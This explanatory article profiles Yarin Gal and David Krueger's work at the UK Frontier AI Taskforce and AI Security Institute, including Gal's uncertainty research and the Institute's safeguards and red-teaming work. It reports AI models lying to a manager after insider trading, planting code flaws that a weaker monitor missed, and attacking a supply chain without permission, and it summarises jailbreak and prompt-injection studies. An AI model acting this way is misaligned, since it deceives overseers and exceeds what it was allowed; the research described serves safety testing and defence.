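# Yarin Gal and David Krueger at the UK Frontier AI Taskforce

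## What did the Taskforce hire Gal and Krueger to do?

Yarin Gal and David Krueger, machine learning researchers who taught at Oxford and Cambridge respectively, began working with the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. The Taskforce was the British government's first AI safety team, a small unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its main job was to test the most capable AI models for dangers, which hardly anyone outside the companies building the models could do at the time.

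The government announced the unit in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became its chair in June and reported jointly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. The unit announced its new name and the hiring of Gal and Krueger on 7 September, in its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In the report, Hogarth justified the unit by arguing that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework".

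Five days later, Hogarth explained the homework line to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, using GPT-4 as his example (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI's own staff had tested the model before release and published their findings, along with their reasons for thinking it was fit for the public. Hogarth thought they had made an earnest effort, but that the arrangement was untenable given how powerful the technology was becoming.

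Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown, in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, quote the government's definition, which covers models that match or exceed the best of the day. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be pushed into doing. It has no pass mark, as the government noted in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Red teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The target is often the model's safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop it from helping with harmful requests.

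Alignment, the field in which Krueger ran a research group, is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the system. The department listed abilities that might lead to it, including deceiving human operators, replicating without help, and adapting when people try to intervene.

### The wording of 7 September

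The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that Gal "will join as Research Director of the Taskforce from Oxford", where he headed the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. He would remain an associate professor there. Krueger would be "working with the Taskforce as it scopes its research programme" in the weeks before the AI Safety Summit, which Sunak was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. This wording suggests that Krueger's job was to help choose what the Taskforce would study, and that it would probably end with the summit, about eight weeks away.

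Only Gal received a title, and later accounts disagree about Krueger's. Press coverage that week differed slightly from the progress report. Computer Weekly wrote that Krueger would work in a "consultative role". BusinessCloud used the same phrase and added that the two men would "build a team to investigate frontier AI risks such as cyber-attacks", which is a bigger job than scoping. The phrase "consultative role" is not in the progress report and probably comes from the government's press release, so the government may have described Krueger's role in two ways on the same day.

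The team-building line needs some caution, because Hogarth had been recruiting since July with Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's AI adviser, and a group of researchers was in place before the announcement. *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*, published by Gal's Oxford college, Christ Church, referred to "Yarin and his new team", but the job of managing the unit went to Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had run Sunak's domestic private office and who became Director on the same day. The progress report did not specify how many days a week either academic would work or how they would divide the research.

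### Why the government wanted academics

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Rajkumar, who had three years of experience and had paused his PhD to come. Hogarth told the Lords this was because brilliant academics had spent a decade leaving universities for companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic, taking their knowledge with them. By contrast, he said, Britain had been able to write sensible rules for fertility treatment because universities and the public sector already understood the technology. He said the state needed people who knew how to fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) and test the limits of its abilities in order to judge how much it could help a hacker.

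Hogarth told the committee that companies were offering such people ten times the government's pay. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, published on 30 October 2023. He did not say why professors in particular suited the work. One plausible reason is that a professor who keeps his university post gives up less by joining. Another is that a professor looks more neutral than someone who has just left an AI company, though Hogarth also recruited from those companies.

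Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was 3 in June, 50 by 7 September, 150 by 30 October and 168 by January 2024. The last figure comes from his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). The government thus went from almost no expertise to a real team in a few months.

The totals show little else. The same total could come from one veteran or several newcomers, and Hogarth did not define frontier experience or say how he counted part-timers. The starting figure of 3 was for a researcher the department employed full time, whereas Gal kept his Oxford job, so the later totals may not measure quite the same thing. More experience also doesn't mean that a team has run any useful tests. In October Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity of our research team", which treats experience and capacity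 as the same quantity.

The total also leaves out what kind of experience it was. When Hogarth had ten frontier researchers, Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out to him that his advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civic society, and said he seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force". Hogarth replied that the board included a practising GP as well as the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and that he was taking the national security risks first because delay there could have serious consequences. His reply is fair as an account of his priorities, but it does not really answer her objection, and neither did hiring two machine learning academics.

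### The programme they joined

The research depended on access to models that the Taskforce did not own. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let his government test new models before release. In June he announced "early or priority access" while his officials were still trying to work out what the phrase meant.

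The officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The weights were the companies' most valuable property, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could do most of what they wanted through a chat interface. But a company that could watch the tests on its own servers might adjust a model to pass them. In a compromise reported by TIME, the companies agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers would ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed laboratory help with it could also do so with a dangerous one.

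So the phrase "deep model access" in the September announcement overstated what the Taskforce had. At the end of October, the Taskforce was still describing its work "to secure" that access. Companies' participation has remained voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Taskforce's successor has no legal power to make a company share a model.

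Outside organisations supplied much of the expertise. The first partners included ARC Evals (later METR), which tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and operate without help, and the security firm Trail of Bits. By 30 October the Taskforce had eleven partners, including Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models. The researchers at first relied on Downing Street's data science team for computing power. The Taskforce also helped launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that did not yet exist when Gal and Krueger arrived.

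This work had to be ready by the first day of the summit, when the Taskforce was to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later published an account of the demonstrations and the research behind them.

The misuse research had two main parts. Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into tasks and compared language models' performance on each with that of experts. The conclusion was that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, though nobody had measured how well novices did without one. The company Faculty AI attacked safeguards and found that basic prompting broke them immediately.

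To study societal harm, researchers had a model give career advice to fictional teenagers. It recommended diplomacy to a teenager interested in French and history 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

Three partners contributed to the session on loss of control. METR showed an AI agent planning a phishing attack on a student volunteer. The agent researched its target well and drafted the email, then got stuck setting up an account to send it from. Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader at an imaginary firm in financial trouble and gave it an illegal tip. GPT-4 acted on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked. Redwood Research had a weaker model check a stronger model's code for flaws the stronger model had planted, and the weaker model missed about half.

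Less detail has been published on unpredictable progress. The closest example is that language models went from answering about 5% of a set of 101 microbiology questions correctly to 60% between 2021 and 2023, though the Institute lists that result under misuse.

The Institute wanted to show policymakers the state of the field, and said the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research". Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the BBC that his team had to search for the scenario, and that the deception was "more of an accident" than a plot.

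It is harder to establish who led the demonstrations. The BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* says that members of the Taskforce presented the trading case and that Apollo carried out the project. The Institute credits its partners by name but doesn't name anyone as the leader of a demonstration. Neither account mentions Gal or Krueger, though they may well have done a good deal of work that these accounts don't record.

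The government was pleased with the effect. A week later the department, reporting on the government's own event, told Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) express less concern about loss of control, concluding that existing models posed no existential risk but that the evidence could not rule one out for later models.

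### From Taskforce to Institute

At the summit the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. The safety research moved to the Institute. The Taskforce's other work, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening the country's AI industry, stayed in the department (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The Institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do foundational safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. It was not a regulator and took no responsibility for any company's decision to release a model.

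Its founding paper set four priorities for evaluation:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with biological and chemical weapons
- societal impacts, including bias, manipulation and effects on democracy
- system safety and security, meaning how well safeguards hold up under attack
- loss of control

Three of these match the themes of the summit demonstrations. Unpredictable progress is no longer on the list, and safeguards are now a separate item. Gal later founded a team working on safeguards, but the paper does not credit him or anyone else with the change.

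The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The original Taskforce is separate from the AI Taskforce that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, launched in July 2026, a unit for public services and economic growth.

The Taskforce soon hired other senior people. In October 2023 it recruited Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on governing very advanced AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms who had helped run a large public red-teaming event. In February 2024 Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a Research Director. He was best known for "debate", a method for aligning systems more capable than people. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, also joined as a Research Director to lead the work on societal impacts, which partly answered Harding. In the same report Hogarth wrote that Krueger was returning to academia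 and advocacy, and that Chowdhury would collaborate in other ways. Leung became Chief Technology Officer that spring, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

Hogarth's February report also described Chowdhury as someone "who we announced as a Research Director in October". The October progress report had said she would be "working with the Taskforce", much the same wording it used for Krueger, but had given her no title. Gal was the only Research Director for about seven weeks if Chowdhury counts as one, or for five months if she doesn't.

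## What was Gal's research on uncertainty?

The website of Gal's research group describes his best-known work as tools that can show users when an AI system is "guessing at random". Gal took his doctorate under Zoubin Ghahramani in the Cambridge machine learning group, then held a research fellowship at St Catharine's College, Cambridge. He moved to Oxford, where he is now Professor of Machine Learning, and in October 2018 he announced the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group (OATML), which he still leads.

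Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that it is a mistake to treat a neural network's largest output probability as its confidence, as people often do. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, converts its internal scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1. Training constrains those scores only for inputs like those in the training data. For other inputs the network extrapolates, and a large extrapolated score becomes a probability close to 1, so a guess can look the same as a well-founded answer.

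They showed the problem by rotating an image of the digit 1 in twelve steps. The network, which had no output for "none of these", classified the first five images as a 1, the next two as a 5 and the last five as a 7.

### The dropout method

Their solution used something many networks already had. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step of training, so that the units don't come to depend too heavily on one another. Engineers normally turn it off when training ends, and the finished network then gives one fixed answer per input. Gal and Ghahramani left it on:

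1. Train the network with dropout in the usual way.
2. Give it a new input, switch off a random set of units, and record the prediction.
3. Repeat with the same input and a different random set each time.
4. Take the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty.

Each random set of units makes a slightly different network. Training fits all of these networks to the same data, so they tend to agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

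The paper also gave a mathematical reason for trusting the spread. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over all the settings of a model that could explain the data, instead of choosing only the best ones. Calculating this distribution exactly takes far too much computation for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that ordinary dropout training already approximates the calculation for a type of statistical model called a deep Gaussian process. Anyone with a network trained with dropout could therefore get uncertainty estimates by running it repeatedly, without retraining it. They used 1,000 runs for their graphs but found that ten could give a reasonable estimate.

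In one experiment they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for a prediction far outside the data. The standard network confidently gave a senseless value. With dropout left on, the average prediction was still wrong, but the spread was wide enough to show that it was unreliable. The spread also depended on the network's design, as it kept growing away from the data with one common type of unit but levelled off with another.

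In a 2019 award profile, MIT Technology Review described German scientists who used the tools to screen for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and referred patients to specialists only when the system was unsure about them.

### Noise and ignorance

For a screening system like that one, it matters why the network is uncertain. The scan may be blurred, so that no amount of training would settle the answer, or the network may have been trained on too few scans of that kind. The second case is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, illustrate the first kind of uncertainty with a fair coin. A model that has learned everything about the coin should still give heads a probability of one half.

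The dropout runs make it possible to separate the two. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written H, which for a yes/no question is 1 bit when the probability of yes is 0.5 and 0 when it is 0 or 1. In general, for a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The part due to noise is the average of the entropies of the separate runs. Epistemic uncertainty is what remains:

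epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017), Gal, Islam and Ghahramani credit this measure to a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and colleagues. Dropout made it easy to calculate for large networks.

Suppose a network has to say whether a scan shows disease:

| Probability of "yes" in each run | Average | Total uncertainty | Noise | Epistemic |
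|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 in half the runs, 0.01 in the other half | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 0.99 in every run | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in the first two rows, so the average alone can't distinguish the two scans. In the first row, every version of the network makes an uncertain prediction. In the second, each version is nearly certain, but their predictions conflict. More training data might well help with the second scan. The measure can't detect an error that every version shares, which is what happens in the third row if the true answer is "no".

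Epistemic uncertainty can also guide data collection, because the examples on which the versions disagree most should be the most useful ones to label. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani needed 335 labelled images to reach 5% error when they chose images this way, compared with 835 when they chose at random. Choosing by total uncertainty required 355, and a still simpler measure required the fewest, 295. The experiment is good evidence that using some kind of uncertainty helps, but weak evidence that separating the two kinds does, at least on clean images of digits.

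### Osband's objection

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a network learns from more data. Ian Osband, a researcher at DeepMind, objected that the spread from dropout does not necessarily shrink. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved a simple version of this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training minimises the average error, so copying every example in a dataset a thousand times changes neither the trained network nor its spread. A Bayesian who has seen one head and one tail should be much less sure that a coin is fair than one who has seen a thousand of each, but dropout with a fixed rate gives the same spread in both cases.

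The three called their proof "somewhat contrived", since nobody trains on a thousand copies of the same data. But their conclusion matters for a system that learns by trial and error, because such a system needs to know which options it has already explored. A spread that does not depend on the amount of evidence is a poor guide to that.

Gal had already been working on the problem. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accepted that the dropout rate should fall towards zero as data accumulates, and let the network learn the rate during training. Their training objective has one term that rewards fitting the data and another that pushes the rate up towards 0.5. The second term is divided by the number of examples, so it has less effect as the dataset grows. In a test on points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates were near 0.5 with ten points and between 0.2 and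 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell.

This answers the objection as Osband's proof states it, because the rate now depends on the amount of data. It doesn't show that the uncertainty shrinks at the right speed, and Osband and colleagues noted that the new method doesn't guarantee this. Rates of 0.2 to 0.4 also seem high for a network trained on 10,000 points from a straight line. Smith and Gal also found that a dropout network could be confident in regions far from its training data, and they proposed combining several networks to address this.

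### Semantic entropy

Language models raised a new difficulty because they can word the same answer in different ways. If a model answers a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", a measure that compares words will treat these as different answers, even though they mean the same thing. Gal's group proposed measuring entropy over meanings instead, first in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) and then in a June 2024 *Nature* paper by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The *Nature* paper came out nine months after Gal joined the Taskforce, but it lists only his Oxford group as his affiliation.

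The paper focuses on confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so a model may well answer differently if asked again. For instance, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

To apply the method, one asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second language model then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Finally, one adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups. In a simpler version, which needs no access to the model's internal probabilities, a group's probability is its share of the answers. Ten answers with one meaning then give an entropy of 0, and an even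 split between two meanings gives 1 bit.

Unlike the dropout method, this method does not separate noise from epistemic uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A question with several correct answers could therefore produce a high score even if the model had learned all of them.

They tested six open models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and school mathematics, with 400 test questions from each. They scored each method by how often it would rank a randomly chosen correct answer as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790. Entropy over words scored 0.691, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers scored 0.687. The test counted every kind of error,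 including those semantic entropy was not designed to catch, so it probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulation.

To apply semantic entropy to longer texts, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, broke them into 150 factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. Semantic entropy again beat the alternatives overall, but asking the model about its own answers did slightly better when the system could discard more than about a fifth of the claims.

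The grouping step can also go wrong. In one case, the model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

In 2025, Gal co-authored a medical test of semantic entropy with Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and others. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy* tested GPT-4o on 1,670 questions adapted from the membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Semantic entropy scored 0.76, against 0.62 for perplexity, a standard measure based on the probabilities of words. On 105 questions whose answers specialists had checked by hand, it scored 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. The 0.97 is impressive but comes from a small sample. The specialists also judged that the grouping had fully worked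 for only 30% of the questions, so the method seems to work even when much of the grouping is flawed.

The study's preprint, *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (2025), breaks down the specialists' marks by the number of groups. When all ten answers fell into one group, the answer was right about 90% of the time. With two groups, it was right about 11% of the time. This difference is useful to a doctor, but about one in ten of the answers that looked most certain was still wrong.

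### Consistent errors

Semantic entropy misses those wrong answers, as in the third row of the table. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues said their method does not cover such cases, which they considered a separate problem with a different cause. How much this gap matters depends on how often models repeat their errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers had the same meaning every time, nearly half were incorrect.

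Tests on newer models have given mixed results. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models and found that semantic entropy scored between 0.752 and 0.884 on trivia, about the same range as in 2024. But many of the wrong answers from one model, Qwen, had an entropy of zero. The team also tried using the scores to decide when a model should decline to answer. When they set a strict limit on another model's error rate on biomedical questions, the actual rate stayed well above it.

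Adding a second signal generally helped. It came from a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. However, this classifier needs labelled examples. In the 2024 tests, a similar classifier did worse when the questions differed from those it had trained on. One of the main attractions of semantic entropy was that it avoided this weakness. Phillips and colleagues also warn that larger models may fail differently from the small ones they tested.

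Semantic entropy is therefore best seen as one useful check among several. Researchers still use it as a standard baseline, as in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), and Gal's group has worked on reducing the computation it needs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 version that estimates the score from the model's internal state, without the repeated sampling.

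### Models trained on other models' output

Gal was also last author on *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), a paper published in *Nature* in July 2024 about what happens when AI-generated text fills the internet and later models train on it. The researchers found that the models degrade over successive generations, which they called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov was then in Gal's Oxford group.

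When language models train on text written by earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a fact appears once in a million sentences, and a new model trains on 100,000 sentences written by an old one. The fact will probably be missing, and later models that learn only from the new one cannot recover it. Over many generations, the output narrows until it barely resembles the original data. In the team's main experiment, each generation of a small language model trained on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

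The severity of model collapse depends on whether generated text replaces human text or is added to it. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) objected that many studies had assumed complete replacement, whereas in practice human and generated text accumulate together in developers' datasets. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reviews the debate and describes keeping some human data as a simple remedy. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues had also concluded that developers must preserve access to human-written data. Their result is a sound warning against training on generated text indiscriminately, but much weaker evidence that future models will get worse.

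## What did Gal build at the Taskforce and the Institute?

Gal writes on his University of Oxford page that he was a Research Director at the Taskforce, "where I founded the Safeguards team". The claim appears in almost the same words in *Yarin Gal*, on the website of his research group, OATML, so the two pages count as one source, Gal himself. The Institute's early progress reports neither confirm nor contradict this. In February 2024 Hogarth listed safeguards as one of four areas for testing and advertised for someone to lead the "Safeguards Analysis" work, but did not mention who had started it.

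The claim is still plausible. Geoffrey Irving, who held the same title, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he mostly advised on research and policy, and that he and his colleagues started a new team shortly after he joined. Gal could have done much the same and left the daily running of his team to whoever was hired through the advertisement.

It is less clear when Gal founded the team. The Taskforce became the Institute in November 2023, so on a literal reading he founded it within about two months of arriving. But he may be using the older name for both bodies, because he also mentions only the Taskforce when he describes himself as a former Research Director, although the Institute still called him Research Director in 2024.

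The Institute's founding plan of November 2023 matches Gal's interests in two places. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made safeguard testing a priority because, it said, existing safeguards could not stop "determined actors". It also listed as a possible research topic "training on data generated by deployed AI systems", which Gal studied in his work on model collapse. These matches don't show that he wrote any of the plan. Many people were worried about safeguards by then, and Faculty AI had just shown at the summit how easily they broke. The plan's lists of priorities and projects also omit uncertainty estimation, the subject Gal was best known for.

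### What the team does

AI companies protect their models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations with separate programs, and banning users who keep trying to misuse them. A jailbreak is a way around these protections, and a universal jailbreak works on one model for many different harmful requests. The team looks for jailbreaks as a determined misuser would, reports them to the developer, and studies better defences.

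Xander Davies, a doctoral student of Gal's at Oxford, leads the work. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the Institute's experts got a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon after it had at first refused. Davies told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. But the Institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily check how often companies fix these problems or how well the fixes work. The Institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

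The team now seems to be part of a larger group. *Xander Davies*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, gives his title as Safeguards Team Lead but describes him as leading the Institute's "Red Teaming group". The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, describes a sub-team under Davies and Eric Winsor that attacks safeguards, builds automated tools to do so, and shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and with other governments.

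The AI Security Institute now studies what models do on their own, as well as how people get round a model's refusals. A separate Control Red Team tests the monitors that AI companies use internally. In September 2026 the Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### Testing agents

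Two of Gal's publications with Institute staff deal with AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. This means an agent might commit fraud itself, while an ordinary chatbot can only give a harmful answer.

*AgentHarm* (2024) was an early attempt to measure this risk. It consists of 110 explicitly malicious tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents worked with simple stand-ins for real tools. It scores whether an agent refuses and, if an attack has overcome its refusal, whether it can still complete the task, because an agent that agrees to commit fraud but can't do it is much less dangerous. The researchers also withheld 30% of the tasks, since a model may do well on a test just because it saw the test in its training data. The models they tested are long out of date, but the Institute still cites its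 work on measuring agent misuse as one of the red team's achievements.

The second project was a public competition in 2025, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) by Andy Zou, Maxwell Lin and 15 colleagues, including Gal and Davies. Contestants competed for prize money on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. They tried to make 22 agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They used prompt injection, feeding an agent text that leads it to disregard its instructions. Of their 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 succeeded.

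That is about one success in 30 attempts, which may sound reassuring. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-30 chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

- 1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 29% after ten attempts
- 1 − (29/30)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97% after a hundred

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works. Still, when the team selected the most effective attacks and ran them on 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so a weakness in one company's product may well exist in its competitors' products too.

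### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusals and monitors leave the dangerous knowledge inside the model. One alternative is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge and keeps the rest. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argued that unlearning cannot be a complete solution. Gal and Krueger are among the paper's 19 authors, both credited with feedback and advice. It appeared about a year after Krueger left the Institute, so it isn't evidence of what the two did together there.

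Their main argument is that unlearning is better suited to removing data than abilities. It suits privacy, where the aim is to remove identifiable items such as one person's records. An ability is much harder to remove because it doesn't depend on any single item. A model made to forget how to make a dangerous chemical may still derive the method from ordinary chemistry, and removing the ordinary chemistry would make the model useless to chemists.

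Fine-tuning on a few examples can often bring the forgotten knowledge back, which suggests that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than erase it. Unlearning can also interfere with a model's other safety measures. It is hard to verify, since a model that fails to answer one version of a question may answer another. Barez and colleagues conclude only that developers should not rely on unlearning alone to control what a model can do.

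An obvious response is to stop the model from learning the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Gal is one of the ten authors, along with Davies and Irving, and is listed under both the Institute and Oxford. The project targeted open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, and which their developers can't monitor or recall. Earlier defences added after training had rarely survived more than a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the model.

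The team built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology and passed any document with at least two of them to the second stage, a small language model trained to tell dangerous material from ordinary biology. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered data. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the first had flagged, about 8% of those in the main training data.

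The filtered models did much worse on questions about the target knowledge, with no measurable loss elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of hostile fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand.

This is a large improvement on earlier defences, but there are several limits:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt or that they found with a search tool.
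- No defence the team tried, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and outside information.
- The test questions covered harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind.
- The models were small, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the four-option questions right, when guessing would get a quarter.

The attacker's 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models originally trained on. So although undoing the filter takes far more work than undoing earlier defences, it may still take far less than training a new model.

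In October 2026 the AI Security Institute tested the same idea on open-weight protein models, which are smaller than language models and learn mostly from biological data. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering was effective and selective in these models but did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. This weakens the case of developers who have cited filtering as a reason why releasing a model's weights is safe, though it doesn't overturn the result for language models.

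### How well safeguards hold

In its first published tests, in April 2024, the Institute found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the models then available to the public. In its fullest account since then, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it had tested, but that some had become much harder to find.

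The best evidence of progress is a comparison of two leading systems released six months apart. Experts tried to get each system to help with biological misuse. They succeeded with the first in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, but the second took over seven hours and required them to invent a new attack. A novice would probably need far longer. Still, this is only one pair of systems, tested in the area that companies defend most heavily, so it can't show how safeguards are improving in general.

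The improvement has been very uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Closed models have a related weakness when companies let customers fine-tune them. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and others, with Gal as last author, showed that a company can't reliably stop misuse by inspecting training examples one at a time, because each example can be harmless on its own.

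The Institute found little sign that more capable models are better at resisting attacks. Differences in models' scores on a test of general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well they resisted attacks from the 2025 competition (R² = 0.097). The Institute concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, safeguards won't improve automatically as models become more capable, and outside testing is useful because it can show which companies have made the effort.

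Results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In February the Institute announced an automated method that found universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. By May, as The New York Times reported, Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. In July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each.

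FAR.AI's result doesn't really conflict with the Institute's, because a model that resisted the attacks in one test might still fail against a skilled team with more time. The gap between the models is probably more informative than the fact that two of them resisted, since someone who wants to misuse a model can choose the weakest.

The Institute doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling, so somebody will eventually release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay that point and give governments and companies time to prepare. The evidence so far supports this aim better than the more ambitious one of making models safe.

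### From Research Director to adviser

Gal was the Taskforce's first Research Director, according to Christ Church. By February 2024 he was one of three Research Directors at the Institute, and the AI Security Institute still listed him in that role on 20 May 2024. By July 2026 he described himself on his Oxford page as an "Expert Advisor" to the Institute and a former Research Director.

On these pages, neither Gal nor the Institute gives a date for the change. The AI Security Institute's profile page, *Yarin Gal*, still had his old title in May 2026, so if the profile was up to date, he changed roles between May and July 2026. But organisations often forget to update such pages, and this one contains little more than his name and title. The *Deep Ignorance* paper shows that he was still affiliated with the Institute in August 2025, but doesn't give his role. The safest conclusion is that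 he changed roles between May 2024 and July 2026.

In November 2026 the AI Security Institute named Chris Summerfield and Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind scientist, as its Research Directors. Neither Gal nor Irving is on that list of leaders. Both had planned to stay on as advisers, so Gal's absence doesn't mean he has cut his ties with the Institute.

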